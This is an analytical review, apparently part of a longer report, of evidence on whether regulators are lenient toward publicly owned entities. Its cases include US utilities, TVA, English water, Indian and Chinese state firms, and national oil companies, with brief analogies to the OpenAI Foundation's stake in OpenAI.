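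Konisky and Teodoro argue that the p-value matters less than usual because their records cover virtually every facility rather than a sample. This is only partly convincing, because although a complete record shows what happened to public utilities in those four years, a few decisions going the other way could have produced a different gap, and the p-value accounts for that kind of chance variation. The evidence shows at most that formal action against public utilities was somewhat rarer, and chance could explain the difference. In an Indiana University press release, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky said that regulators are "less likely to come down hard" on public violators. That is fair for fines on power plants and hospitals, but a little strong for the rest.

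### Large and small water systems

*The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008) had already compared public and private water systems and concluded that ownership hardly mattered. It used records of every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003, about 53,000 active systems by the last year. Compliance was more strongly linked to the number of utilities in a county. Systems had fewer violations of both kinds in counties with many utilities, where customers and regulators could compare a utility with its neighbours.

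In a footnote, Konisky and Teodoro disputed this reading, saying that Wallsten and Kosec had found several differences between public and private systems, and that these were broadly consistent with their own findings after allowing for differences in method. That is about half right, because the differences depended on the size of the system. Among smaller systems, Wallsten and Kosec found that private ownership went with fewer contaminant violations but more monitoring violations. Among larger ones, especially those serving over 100,000 people, the pattern reversed. More than four in five of the private systems in 2003 served 500 people or fewer, and many of them seem to have been mobile-home parks, apartment blocks and resorts.

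Konisky and Teodoro looked only at utilities serving at least 10,000 people, so their results are best compared with Wallsten and Kosec's for larger systems. Both studies found that big public utilities neglect their monitoring more than big private ones, but they disagree about contaminants in the largest systems. They may disagree because Konisky and Teodoro also counted failures to treat water properly, which were too rare in Wallsten and Kosec's data to analyse. The difference could also be chance, because only 50 private systems served more than 100,000 people in 2003, and a few bad ones could account for the result.

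A later, larger comparison gives the contaminant gap some support. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) covered 317,587 water systems between 1988 and 2017 and found that public systems had more health-related violations than private ones but fewer monitoring violations. The gap in health-related violations was wider among systems serving more than 50,000 people, the opposite of what Wallsten and Kosec's results would suggest.

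The gaps between individual public and private systems were very small. With no controls for time or place, a public system had about 0.010 more contaminant violations a year than a private one. Controlling for year, state and system size cut this to about 0.005, and comparing systems within the same municipality cut it further. Much of the apparent effect of ownership therefore came from where the public systems were.

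Fu and colleagues also said they did not believe that public systems' water was less safe than private systems'. Testing costs little and fixing contaminated water can cost a great deal, so an operator who suspects a problem may prefer to miss the test. Missing it is also less likely to bring an administrative order, which states issued for 8.8% of contaminant violations and only 4.0% of monitoring violations. In the comments attached to the records, Fu and colleagues found a substantial number of private systems that had missed a required sample and never sent it in.

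Cities don't choose at random which waterworks to sell, which weakens all these comparisons. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, partly addressed this by following municipal systems in four US states before and after private companies bought them, and comparing each with municipal systems that had been similarly likely to be sold. After the sale, the systems had about 1.4 fewer violations than the comparison group, a large drop given the sample average of 1.17. An index of regulated contaminants also fell by 20%, and an index of those that threaten health immediately fell by 30%, so better paperwork is unlikely to explain the whole drop in violations.

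This is the best evidence here that private ownership can improve compliance. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the owner's motives, because the buyers are often bigger than a single town's waterworks and have a wider network of experts. Customers may also pay for the improvement, since Sorensen Montoya found higher bills at private systems. More importantly, a fall in violations after a sale doesn't show whether the regulator had been lenient before it.

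### Does punishment work on public bodies?

The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson addressed that question more directly by studying what happens after a regulator acts. They used monthly records from September 1997 to January 2016 on large wastewater dischargers in six US states. IPSR's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a summary by the University of Kansas research institute that supported the work, reports a sample of 728 private facilities and 1,787 government-owned ones. The government-owned facilities included 1,346 municipal sewage works and 441 others, such as public hospitals and power plants.

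Enforcement actions reduced later violations at government-owned facilities but had no measurable effect at private ones. This goes against the idea that penalties fail on public bodies because the money only moves between public accounts. Earnhart and Jacobson suspect that public managers have motives other than money, and a manager who answers to a mayor may well fear an embarrassing letter from the regulator more than a company fears a modest fine. They also found no sign that regulators were lenient with municipal sewage works, which received enforcement actions more often than private facilities did.

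That last result is weak evidence about leniency, because municipal works also violated their discharge limits more, which ought to bring more enforcement. The other government-owned facilities drew less attention than private ones but also broke their limits less. A test of leniency needs the chance of punishment for the same violation, which neither comparison gives. The results are still awkward for Konisky and Teodoro, because one group of public facilities had more violations and more enforcement than private firms, while the other had less of both.

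The records may also be misleading. Earnhart and Jacobson found that municipal works reported violations much more diligently than private facilities, so some of the municipal works' extra violations may just reflect better reporting. Wolverton (2026), an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, studied the first American programme that made dischargers report online. Reporting became more complete and discharges fell, but recorded violations rose, and the effects were larger at publicly owned facilities. So some public facilities had been reporting poorly before, which seems to contradict Earnhart and Jacobson. Size is again the most likely explanation. Earnhart and Jacobson studied major dischargers, whereas Wolverton also found larger effects among minor ones, and small-town plants may have kept worse records than big-city ones.

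Public utilities may also break rules because they lack the money to comply. Anica and Elbakidze, in *Financial Assistance and Environmental Compliance*, studied subsidized federal-state loans to sewage plants in nine states between 2010 and 2018. Plants that received loans had worse records than those that did not, and they reduced their violations within two years of getting the money. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since a plant that applies in a bad year tends to do better the next, but it is consistent with a shortage of funds having caused some of the violations. In *Environmental Regulation*, a 2015 policy brief on their findings, Teodoro and Konisky list subsidies among the possible remedies, along with stronger political leadership of the regulated agencies and changes to regulators' incentives.

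### Regulators without a stake

All of this research is limited as a guide to owner-regulators because the regulator seldom has a financial stake in the plant. In Konisky and Teodoro's data, local governments owned 3,960 of the 4,329 public facilities, or about 91%, while federal and state agencies enforced the law.

Federal and state governments owned only 285 of the facilities, including hospitals and some small waterworks. These cases come closest to an owner-regulator, because owner and enforcer might belong to the same government, but there are too few of them to say much. When Konisky and Teodoro checked their results at each level of government, the compliance gap held in drinking water and mostly held in air pollution, with exceptions for state and tribal bodies. The enforcement results were mixed, which they blamed on small samples. They also combined federal and state enforcement,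 so their results don't distinguish a state agency policing a state hospital from the federal agency policing it.

They show that some leniency on fines can arise without any financial interest. Learning how much a financial interest adds requires looking at particular cases.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the law

The Tennessee Valley Authority is a closer analogue, since its owner and its regulator belong to the same government. Its fight over the Tellico Dam was part of a pattern. The political scientist Robert Durant found in his 1985 book, *When Government Regulates Itself*, that TVA had also resisted the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Konisky and Teodoro read his evidence as supporting Wilson and Rachal's prediction, though Durant was ultimately optimistic about government's ability to regulate itself. He also warned that "extreme caution is warranted" in generalizing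 from a single comparative case study.

In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hancock v. Train* that Kentucky could not require federal facilities, including TVA's coal plants, to obtain state air-pollution permits. Congress removed that protection the following year, so it did not always exempt TVA from the rules as it did with the dam.

The second episode allows a rough comparison with private companies. In November 1999 the government accused several electricity companies of rebuilding old coal plants without adding the modern pollution controls the law required. The Justice Department sued seven private companies, including American Electric Power, but the Environmental Protection Agency issued an administrative order against TVA instead. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that such an order had no binding force until the agency proved a violation in court, which left the agency with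 little to enforce.

American Electric Power settled in 2007, agreeing to pay a $15 million penalty and spend about $4.6 billion on controls. TVA settled in 2011, agreeing to pay a $10 million penalty and spend between $3 billion and $5 billion on controls. The terms were fairly similar, though the companies differ in size. Public ownership seems to have given TVA about four more years before it settled, although the particular courts and lawyers involved may explain some of the delay. People living downwind were exposed to smoke for those extra years, a harm that would not show up in a count of penalties.

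TVA and Tellico became famous because they were extreme. Wallsten and Kosec make a similar complaint about case studies of water utilities, which are rarely chosen at random and tend to cover exceptional cases. TVA is good evidence that a publicly owned firm can resist its regulator, but not of how often that happens.

### English and Welsh rivers after the double role ended

The regional water authorities combined the roles of operator and regulator most closely, and critics in the 1980s called them both poacher and gamekeeper. The 1985 national survey of rivers found that water quality had slipped slightly since 1980, after decades of improvement. But the authorities were also short of money. Central government limited their borrowing to hold down public debt, so they put off spending on treatment works. An authority that prosecuted its own works would have been demanding repairs that the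 Treasury would not let it pay for. It is hard to tell from the decline whether the conflict of interest or the borrowing limits harmed the rivers more.

The 1989 reform created the rivers authority, sold the water companies to investors and set up an economic regulator, Ofwat, to control their prices, all at the same time. In 1996 the rivers authority became part of the Environment Agency. The companies spent heavily on treatment in the following years, and many rivers got cleaner. European law required much of that spending, and customers paid for it through higher bills, so separating the regulator from the companies explains only part of the improvement. Wallsten and Kosec cite a 2001 study by David Saal and David Parker that found higher prices after privatization but little gain in productivity. They also cite research, based largely on interviews, which concluded that comparing the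 ten companies improved regulation.

The later record of the private companies is much worse. Southern Water made nearly 7,000 illegal discharges of sewage between 2010 and 2015. Ofwat found in 2019 that the company had deliberately misreported how its sewage works were performing, and in 2021 a court fined it £90 million after the Environment Agency prosecuted. Across England, the Environment Agency counted 75 serious pollution incidents by water companies in 2024, up from 47 the year before.

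By then neither of the old explanations applied. The regulator owned no sewage works, and the companies could borrow freely, and several borrowed heavily. But the government had cut the Environment Agency's grant for environmental protection by about two-thirds during the 2010s, and the companies took many of the samples on which the agency judged them. In the model from the last section, the regulator had a stake *s* of zero but saw only part of the harm *H*. A company that could hide its discharges could also save the cost of preventing them, the kind of saving Hart and colleagues expected a private owner to make.

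## Do regulators favour state banks and state-controlled companies?

American environmental regulators rarely earn anything from the power stations and waterworks they regulate. Until 2007, however, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, supervised the country's banks and also owned 59.7% of the largest one, the State Bank of India. If its inspectors had reported bad loans there, the Reserve Bank's own shares would have lost value.

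### Central banks that sold their stakes

The Indian government bought the Reserve Bank's whole stake in State Bank of India on 29 June 2007 for 355 billion rupees, then nearly $9 billion. Rediff reported that the purchase was meant to let the central bank concentrate on its core job of regulating banks. According to Business Standard's *Govt buys RBI stake in SBI for Rs 35,531cr*, the government paid 1,130 rupees a share, about 26% below that day's closing price. Because the government also owns the Reserve Bank, the discount only moved value between two public bodies.

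The sale moved the shares from the supervisor to the Finance Ministry, so the state still owned them. When the Rajya Sabha (2007), the upper house of India's parliament, debated the change that August, one member said that the move looked harmless but raised many doubts, given the government's general approach to owning financial institutions.

Russia's central bank made a similar sale in 2020, when the government bought its controlling stake in Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The central bank said it wanted to end the conflict between owning a bank and supervising it, but this was probably not the only motive. The government paid from its National Wealth Fund, which holds surplus oil revenue, and the central bank transferred much of the money to the federal budget, where ministers could spend it.

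The two sales show that both governments thought it was hard to defend a central bank owning a bank it supervised. They are not evidence that either central bank had been lenient with its own bank, since a supervisor may sell its shares merely because outsiders cannot check whether the stake affects its decisions.

### What the Reserve Bank still could not do

In early 2018 Punjab National Bank, another large Indian state bank, disclosed a fraud of nearly 127 billion rupees, or about $2 billion. Companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi had obtained fraudulent guarantees from the bank and used them to borrow from banks abroad, as The Quint described. Politicians and commentators asked why the Reserve Bank had not caught it.

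The Reserve Bank's governor, Urjit Patel, replied that March in a lecture, *Banking regulatory powers should be ownership neutral* (Patel 2018), which listed powers the Reserve Bank had over private banks but not over state banks. The Reserve Bank could not remove a state bank's directors or managers, replace its board, force it to merge, withdraw its licence or start its liquidation. The government appointed the directors, and the Finance Ministry regulated the state banks alongside the Reserve Bank, under separate laws. A 2017 joint assessment by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which Patel quoted, described an "inherent conflict of interest" in how India supervised these banks.

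Patel argued that managers of India's state banks had less to fear than managers of its private banks. Criminal cases over bank fraud were so slow that they deterred few people at either kind of bank. Private bank managers also had to worry that investors might refuse to supply capital and that the Reserve Bank could dismiss them. State banks had less to fear from investors because lenders assumed that the government would rescue them, which is the soft budget constraint again. Patel reasoned that the government should therefore want a stricter regulator for its own banks, but India had given them a weaker one. He thought this might be because the government had originally nationalized the banks to control who got credit.

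The Reserve Bank restricts weak banks under a scheme called prompt corrective action. As an example of the result, he said that heads of state banks felt comfortable telling reporters that business would go on as usual under the scheme, because the government, not the Reserve Bank, decided whether they kept their jobs.

Patel was defending his own institution, and the columnist A. K. Bhattacharya noted in *Face-off or glasnost?* that the lecture answered an earlier statement by the finance minister, Arun Jaitley. The Punjab National Bank case also has more than one possible explanation. In three circulars in 2016, the Reserve Bank told banks to fix the weakness that the fraudsters used, and Punjab National Bank ignored them. Perhaps it did so because it had little to fear from the Reserve Bank, as Patel's argument implies. But the Reserve Bank could also have checked whether the bank had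 complied. Patel himself said that no regulator can catch every fraud and that private banks have frauds too.

The legal gap exists whatever caused this fraud. Researchers usually look for a different kind of leniency, in which a regulator could punish a firm but chooses not to. Here the government, as owner, had written the weaker treatment into law, and that did not change when the Reserve Bank gave up its shares in the State Bank in 2007.

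### Political lending is not lax supervision

Three studies often cited as evidence that state banks get special treatment do not measure supervision. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer found in 2002 that countries where the government owned more of the banking system in 1970 later had slower financial development and slower growth. In 2004 Paola Sapienza compared loans to similar Italian companies and found that state banks charged lower interest than private ones, especially where the political party affiliated with the bank was strong. Serdar Dinç found in 2005 that government-owned banks in emerging markets increased their lending in election years relative to private banks.

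These are good reasons to think that politicians use state banks for their own purposes. A supervisor might tolerate the resulting loans, object to them and be overruled, or not notice them. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to compare how supervisors treated state and private banks in the same condition.

India's record of prompt corrective action is partial evidence against simple leniency towards state banks. By early 2018 the Reserve Bank had put 11 of the 21 state banks under the scheme, so it was willing to act against them publicly. But state banks also had far more bad loans than private ones, and the scheme applies when a bank crosses set limits, which leaves the supervisor less room to favour them. The count also doesn't show how much the restrictions hurt. If Patel was right about the managers' attitude, a state bank and a private bank could receive the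 same formal restriction and only the private bank's managers would feel threatened by it.

### Fraud at Chinese listed companies

China offers much more evidence on punishment, because the state controls about half of the country's listed companies and a state regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, punishes fraud at all of them.

Early research on this market found that, among state-owned companies, those in which the state held a larger share faced fewer enforcement actions. The gap narrowed after March 2001, when a new rule on inspecting listed companies strengthened the commission's powers. *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and attributes the gap to the regulator and the companies belonging to the same political hierarchy.

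There is an innocent explanation too, which is that companies with a larger state share commit less fraud. Their managers may have less need to impress investors, because the state helps them to borrow and rescues them when they get into trouble. The number of punishments can't settle this, as a made-up example shows. Take three groups of 1,000 companies:

| Group | Companies that commit fraud | Chance of punishment | Companies punished |
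|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| State companies, if they are more honest | 75 | 40% | 30 |
| State companies, if regulators go easy on them | 150 | 20% | 30 |

Regulators punish 30 state companies in both of the lower rows, but state companies commit a quarter less fraud than private ones in one row and 50% more in the other. The number of punishments therefore doesn't show how much fraud state companies commit. This problem is smaller in environmental regulation, because regulators can measure what comes out of a chimney or a tap, whereas a company that falsifies its accounts is trying to leave no record of the violation.

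In *Does the form of state ownership and political connections influence...*, Wang, Ashton and Liu (2024) tried to estimate the two middle columns separately. They collected regulators' sanction reports by hand and matched them to 21,848 yearly observations of listed companies from 2007 to 2018. Regulators punished financial statement fraud in 832 of these, or 3.8%. The most common offence was hiding or misreporting information, such as deals with related companies. The study excluded banks and other financial companies, so its results don't show how China supervises its state banks.

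Their method treats each punishment as two events. Let *F* be 1 if a company commits fraud in a given year, and let *D* be 1 if regulators would punish that fraud. Outsiders see only the product, *Z = F × D*. The probability of a punishment is

*P(Z = 1) = Φ(x_F β_F, x_D β_D, ρ)*

where Φ is the bivariate normal distribution, *x_F* is a list of things that affect whether a company commits fraud, and *x_D* is a list of things that affect whether regulators catch it. The coefficients β_F and β_D measure how much each item matters. The correlation ρ allows for unmeasured causes that affect both.

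The data can separate *F* from *D* only if some items appear in one list and not the other. Wang and colleagues assumed that supervisory board size and directors' age affect only the temptation to commit fraud, and that debt, sales growth and share returns affect only the regulator's attention. The model therefore attributes frequent punishment of companies with small supervisory boards to more fraud, and frequent punishment of companies whose shares have fallen to closer scrutiny. The state's shareholding is in both lists, so it can affect both temptation and attention.

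Wang and colleagues found that a larger state shareholding was associated with more fraud and a lower chance of punishment for it (bottom row of the table). This pattern came from companies controlled by local governments. Among companies controlled by the central government, a larger state share was associated with less fraud. The researchers suggest that several central bodies, including the National Audit Office, watch the central companies closely. The commission's regional offices handle the less serious cases, and their staff rank low enough for local officials to put pressure on them.

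This is the most direct evidence of leniency towards state-controlled companies outside American environmental law, but it depends heavily on the two lists. A manager whose sales are falling might well be more tempted to falsify the accounts, in which case sales growth belongs in both. Wang and colleagues got similar results with several financial measures in both lists, which is reassuring, although the estimates then depend on fewer differences between the lists. To rule out the possibility that troubled companies attract state investment, they also predicted each company's state shareholding from the average in its industry and province. That works only if the local average has no separate effect on fraud or punishment. I doubt this holds in a province where the state dominates an industry, since the regional office there may be under more pressure to overlook fraud.

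The measure of ownership is also rough. Although the state held 9.2% of the average company's shares, central and local governments ultimately controlled 51% of the companies, so the 9.2% probably leaves out many shares that the state holds through other state-owned companies. *D* also combines failing to notice a fraud with noticing it but declining to punish it. Only declining to punish is clearly leniency, but a regulator that prefers not to look for fraud can produce the same numbers.

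Officials sometimes warn state-owned companies before an inspection. Lin and colleagues cite research by Huihua Nie, who found that Chinese coal mines owned by local governments often learned of safety inspections in advance and stopped production until the inspectors had left. Those mines would have had clean inspection records as a result.

Wang and colleagues also studied a reform that resembles a stock market listing. Many of the state's shares in listed companies used to be non-tradable. From 2005 the commission made companies convert these into ordinary shares, and the process was complete by the end of 2011. Wang and colleagues found that state ownership after the reform was associated with more fraud and less punishment, and they argue that the state's wealth had become sensitive to share prices. The argument matters for the OpenAI Foundation, whose shares will become easier to sell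 if OpenAI goes public. But the evidence is weak, because the data begin in 2007, when the reform was well under way. This leaves few earlier years for comparison, so the result may mostly repeat the main finding.

### Security flaws in Chinese apps

Lin and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden violations by studying security flaws in apps, which a computer can detect. In June 2016 China's legislature gave preliminary approval to a Cybersecurity Law that required companies to fix and report security flaws in their software, with fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for the company and 100,000 yuan for the people responsible. A security firm had scanned every version of China's most-downloaded Android apps for 120 types of flaw. Lin and colleagues matched 6,211 of these apps to the ownership records of the 4,558 companies that made them, and tracked the number of flaws each month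 through 2016 and 2017. The average app had 25.6 flaws.

They then compared how much apps from different companies improved after June 2016, allowing for lasting differences between apps and for trends in each province, industry and type of app. Apps from companies registered as state-owned lost about 2.4 more flaws than other apps (standard error 1.04), roughly 10% of the average, but this estimate comes from only 91 apps. Under a broader definition that included any company in which the state held at least half the shares, apps from state-owned companies lost about 1.7 more flaws than apps from private companies (standard error 0.76).

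State ownership was associated with better compliance here, the opposite of the result for financial fraud. But before the law, apps from registered state-owned companies had more flaws than other apps, so some of their progress was probably catching up. A company that starts with more flaws usually has more easy ones to fix.

Lin and colleagues also argue that a small state stake makes compliance worse. They think a minority stake gives a company some protection from regulators but gives the state little control, while a majority stake gives the state enough control to outweigh the protection. Their fitted curve puts the change in flaws, relative to private companies, at about *11.0s − 13.0s²*, where *s* is the state's share. That is 1.7 extra flaws at a 20% stake, a peak of 2.3 extra at 42%, and 2 fewer at full ownership.

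The evidence for this curve is weak. In a simple comparison, companies in which the state held less than half had 0.7 more flaws than private companies, with a standard error of 0.6, so the difference could easily be chance. The peak of the curve has a standard error of 45 percentage points, so the data hardly show where it lies, or even whether it lies between 0 and 100%. The formula gives about 2 extra flaws for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, but the curve may not apply there, because the Foundation also appoints the company's directors, which a Chinese minority shareholder usually cannot do.

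The improvement was concentrated in state-owned companies that a government body owned directly or through at most two other companies. Their apps lost about 3 more flaws than private companies' apps. For state-owned companies further down the ownership chain, the difference was about 1 flaw and not statistically significant. This suggests that the improvement depended on someone in government being able to give the managers orders and hold them responsible.

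The other result concerns the cost of compliance. Many apps earn money through advertising software that brings in security flaws, so fixing the flaws can mean giving up revenue. Lin and colleagues found no clear difference between state and private owners among apps with a lot of this software, but the curve appeared among apps with little of it. State owners seem to have pushed for compliance when it was fairly cheap and behaved like private owners when it threatened income, as the owner-regulator model would predict if *V*, the loss in value, is large. However, splitting the sample leaves few state-owned apps in each half, so this is suggestive at best.

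Lin and colleagues measured flaws, not penalties, so their results can't show whether regulators were lenient. They show that state-owned companies sometimes behave better than private ones, so a low number of penalties may reflect good behaviour rather than leniency. The state may also have different incentives in accounting fraud and app security, because exposing a fraud embarrasses the officials who own the company, whereas fixing a security flaw shows that they are carrying out a law the leadership cares about.

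### Competition cases against state firms

Competition authorities punish firms for fixing prices or shutting out rivals. *Competition Law and State-Owned Enterprises* (2018), a background note by the OECD's staff, says there is always a risk that they enforce the law too weakly against state-owned enterprises. But it finds that in most jurisdictions the laws and the steady flow of new cases point to no difference in enforcement between state and private firms.

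That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because it relies on the existence of cases rather than a comparison of rates. An authority can open many cases against state firms and still open fewer than their conduct warrants, or settle them more leniently. The note itself describes several ways this could happen.

In a 2014 survey of 36 jurisdictions that the OECD cites, 34% exempted state-owned enterprises with public-service duties from the law altogether. As with India's banks, this cannot be detected by counting penalties, because there are no cases against the exempt firms for the authority to drop.

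Authorities also seem to be more cautious in sectors such as railways and energy, where they have sometimes closed a case by accepting promises of better behaviour instead of imposing a fine. This may be sensible, as it may have been for the American regulators who fined public power plants less often than private ones. The OECD advises authorities to ask whether they would have accepted the same promises from a private firm. In Brazil, the state-controlled Banco do Brasil had contracts giving it exclusive rights to make payroll loans to some civil servants. It argued that only the central bank could judge competition in banking, but gave up the exclusive rights in a settlement.

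Courts and tribunals may overturn the penalties that competition authorities do impose on state-owned companies. India's competition commission imposed its first major fine on a state-owned enterprise, Coal India, in 2013. An appeal tribunal set the ruling aside, and Coal India received a smaller penalty in 2017. In 2012 Italy's competition authority fined the state railway group, Ferrovie dello Stato, €300,000 for keeping a new competitor off an important line. It found that the railway had delayed the competitor's request and had given misleading figures for its own costs, which the transport ministry used to decide how much service the competitor could run. In 2014 a court overturned the fine, partly because it held that the competition authority had no right to question the ministry's decision.

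The Italian case matters despite its small fine. The government owned the railway, and one of its ministries regulated access to the track. The ministry relied on the railway's own numbers and reached a decision that suited the railway. When a separate authority objected, the ministry's decision protected the railway from the penalty. But private firms also win appeals, and the OECD's examples don't show how often they win compared with state firms. OECD staff concluded that direct interference by governments did not seem to be the main obstacle in domestic cases, and gave more weight to the courts and to practical difficulties such as working out a state firm's costs.

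### When private companies also answer to the state

All the Chinese comparisons assume that a private company is a fair example of a firm without state ties. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2014) argues that this is often untrue in China, where large private companies receive subsidies, help carry out government policy, have politically connected owners and are subject to state control by means outside the law. The state also has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholding suggests. They pay it little or nothing in dividends, and it often fails to get its major decisions carried out. In Milhaupt and Zheng's view, the state influences these companies mainly as a regulator rather than as a shareholder, and successful companies of both kinds prosper by keeping close ties to those in power.

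If Milhaupt and Zheng are right, a comparison of state and private companies will understate how much political ties protect a company, because many of the private companies have the same protection. There is a hint of this in Wang and colleagues' data. They found a measurable relation between state ownership and fraud or punishment only at companies where neither the chief executive nor the chairman was a current or former official. Their explanation is that connected executives have careers to lose if regulators catch them. Another possibility, closer to Milhaupt and Zheng's argument, is that a company with a well-connected chairman gains little extra protection from having the state as a shareholder.

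The evidence on apps suggests that ownership matters, and Milhaupt and Zheng don't claim otherwise. The apps of state-owned companies improved faster than the rest, and the number of ownership layers between a company and the government made a difference. Neither would have been true if the state could direct private companies as easily as its own. Milhaupt and Zheng's article also appeared before the Cybersecurity Law, and the state's control over its own companies may have tightened since.

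Their objection has more force against the idea that the state's financial interest causes the leniency. A government that collects almost no dividends from a company has little income to protect by sparing it. Officials at the securities commission and managers of a local state company share political superiors, but a politically connected private company can have those superiors too. The Chinese evidence therefore shows more clearly that regulators are careful with firms their superiors care about than what a stake does by itself. India's central bank itself held shares in the State Bank before 2007, which makes it a closer match for the OpenAI Foundation, but the case against it always rested on how the arrangement looked rather than on a record of favours to the State Bank.

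## What happened where the state both earned from oil and policed it?

National oil companies such as Saudi Aramco, Malaysia's Petronas and Mexico's Pemex look for a country's oil, produce it and sell it, often with foreign partners. Many also do jobs that elsewhere belong to the government. *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* (Heller and Marcel, 2012), a study of countries with little experience of managing oil, describes companies that began providing public services after the nationalizations of the 1970s because their governments were weak. Some national oil companies also award drilling licences and supervise the other companies on the oilfields, so they regulate their competitors and themselves.

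### Why a state wants its oil to keep flowing

Oil usually sells for much more than it costs to produce, and governments often take most of the difference. These earnings can make up as much as 70% of a country's GDP, according to *Managing petroleum sector performance* (Doric and Dimovski, 2018). In Mexico, oil paid for about a third of the federal budget in the 2000s. Voters notice when a government loses this money and has to cut spending, borrow or raise other taxes.

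Taxes also give the government a financial interest in private oil companies. Norway takes 78% of the profits from oil production in its waters, whichever company earns them. It also owns 67% of Equinor, the national oil company (called Statoil until 2018). When Equinor loses a dollar of profit in Norway, the state loses about 93 cents, 78 in tax and about 15 as a shareholder. When Shell loses a dollar of profit there, the state loses 78 cents. A Norwegian regulator that cared only about the state's income would therefore be nearly as lenient with Shell as with Equinor.

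The state's loss from a shutdown depends on how soon it needs the money, because the oil stays in the ground and the company can sell it later. Suppose a state-owned field has $6 billion of profit left in it and earns $300 million a month. If a regulator closes it for a month, $300 million disappears from this year's budget. But most of that is only a delay, and at an interest rate of 5% a year the real loss is about $25 million. In the earlier model of an owner-regulator, a patient owner would put *V*, the value lost by halting, at $25 million, while a minister with a budget to balance might put it at $300 million. (An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival for good, so the OpenAI Foundation can't assume that its losses from a delay would be this small.)

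### Norway's three bodies

Norway set up Statoil in 1972, soon after companies found oil in its part of the North Sea, and divided the industry's management among three public bodies. The ministry made policy and oversaw licensing, Statoil produced and sold oil, and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate supervised all the companies, including Statoil. The directorate also advised the ministry on technical questions and, as Doric and Dimovski describe, checked the companies' production and spending. These checks mattered because a company that exaggerates its costs pays less tax. Development agencies have since recommended this "Norwegian model" to many other oil producers.

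Statoil had privileges over its competitors for about twenty years, until Norway's trade agreement with the European Union ended them in the 1990s. Its income grew so fast that in 1985 parliament redirected much of it straight to the state. A few years later, the chief executive and the board lost their jobs over a huge overspend at its Mongstad refinery. PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University, calls the history "messy and political" but credits Norway with a system that could restrain Statoil at a few key moments. In 1985 and after the Mongstad overspend, politicians restrained the company as representatives of its owner, and the directorate played a smaller part. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, the Stanford study by Thurber and Istad behind PESD's description, also concludes that Norway's success depended on much more than how it divided responsibility for oil, since it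 already had a skilled civil service and parties that competed for power.

For three decades the directorate was responsible both for getting the most out of the oilfields and for the safety of their workers. In 2004 the government moved responsibility for safety to a new Petroleum Safety Authority, which answered to the labour ministry instead of the petroleum ministry. That November, gas burst through the seabed beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform. It did not ignite, and the crew regained control of the well. The new authority blamed a long series of failures in how Statoil had planned and carried out the work, and Statoil accepted a fine of 80 million kroner, then about $12 million.

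The state owned more than 70% of Statoil at the time, so Norway was clearly able to punish its own company, although one case doesn't show whether a private company would have paid more. A column in World Oil (2016) credited "strict supervision involving workers" with preventing the worst environmental damage so far, but noted that Statoil had considerable political influence. Norwegian workers elect safety representatives who can stop work they think is dangerous. This gives some of the power to halt production to people who would be hurt in an accident and collect none of the oil revenue.

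### When separating the functions helped

Norway's success doesn't prove that its model works, because a rich democracy with an honest civil service might have done well with almost any arrangement. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, compared ten countries that had organized their oil industries in very different ways. They concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating the commercial, policy and regulatory functions. The best arrangement depended on how capable the country's public institutions were and whether its leaders faced serious political rivals:

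| | Capable institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong political competition | Separation works, as in Norway | The hardest case, because no single body can control the industry and separation is difficult to carry out |
| A leader without serious rivals | One body often does all the jobs adequately, but this may not survive a change in politics | Combining the jobs may work better until institutions improve |

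An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, gave Nigeria as an example of the hardest case and advised reformers there to aim for small, lasting improvements.

Political competition probably helps because a party that expects to lose the next election has a reason to want an independent regulator, which can restrain its rivals once they control the oil company. Doric and Dimovski call this condition political stability, but a country whose leader never faces a serious challenge may also be very stable. Thurber and colleagues found that in such countries one body could often do all the jobs.

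Malaysia shows how combining the two roles can work. A 1974 law gave Petronas, the state oil company, ownership of the country's oil, and the company both produces oil and supervises the other producers. It has a good reputation among national oil companies, and for most of its history it answered to a single coalition, which governed from independence until 2018.

Heller and Marcel looked more closely at the countries with weak institutions, using a dozen current and historical cases. They found that poorer states had done better technically and economically when they concentrated money and skilled people in the national oil company. A country with few trained engineers cannot staff a company, a ministry and a regulator at once, and a national oil company can often pay better than the civil service. But too much concentration could make it harder to hold anyone to account. Separating the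 roles could improve accountability, though many attempts to do so never became established. Heller worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker support than the same result from two separate teams would be.

Angola illustrates both halves of this finding. Until 2019 its national oil company, Sonangol, awarded licences, supervised foreign companies and produced oil itself, and Angola became one of Africa's largest oil producers. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that it could not account for about $32 billion of state money from the previous few years. The IMF later traced most of the gap to money Sonangol had spent on the government's behalf outside the budget.

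Other research is more favourable to separation. Doric and Dimovski studied ten European countries and concluded that it improves performance. But they chose countries with broadly similar politics and institutions, and some of them, such as Malta, produce little or no oil. They also cite an estimate by Kemal that a country raises its national income by around 10% when it creates a separate regulator and makes its oil company purely commercial. That seems too large, because if oil provided a fifth of a country's income and the whole gain came through oil, oil income would have to rise by half. Governments that reorganize their oil industry often change their taxes and contracts at the same time, and these changes may account for much of the gain.

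None of this research measures safety. Heller and Marcel took their performance tests partly from Thurber and colleagues. They asked whether a country's rules encouraged efficient production and gave the state a fair share of the revenue, and whether the state monitored companies and collected what they owed. A country that skipped rig inspections could score well on most of these tests until it had a serious accident. Safety is probably closer to accountability, which Heller and Marcel judged separately, because a company can hide poor maintenance just as it can hide money. The success of combined bodies at producing oil is therefore little reassurance about safety.

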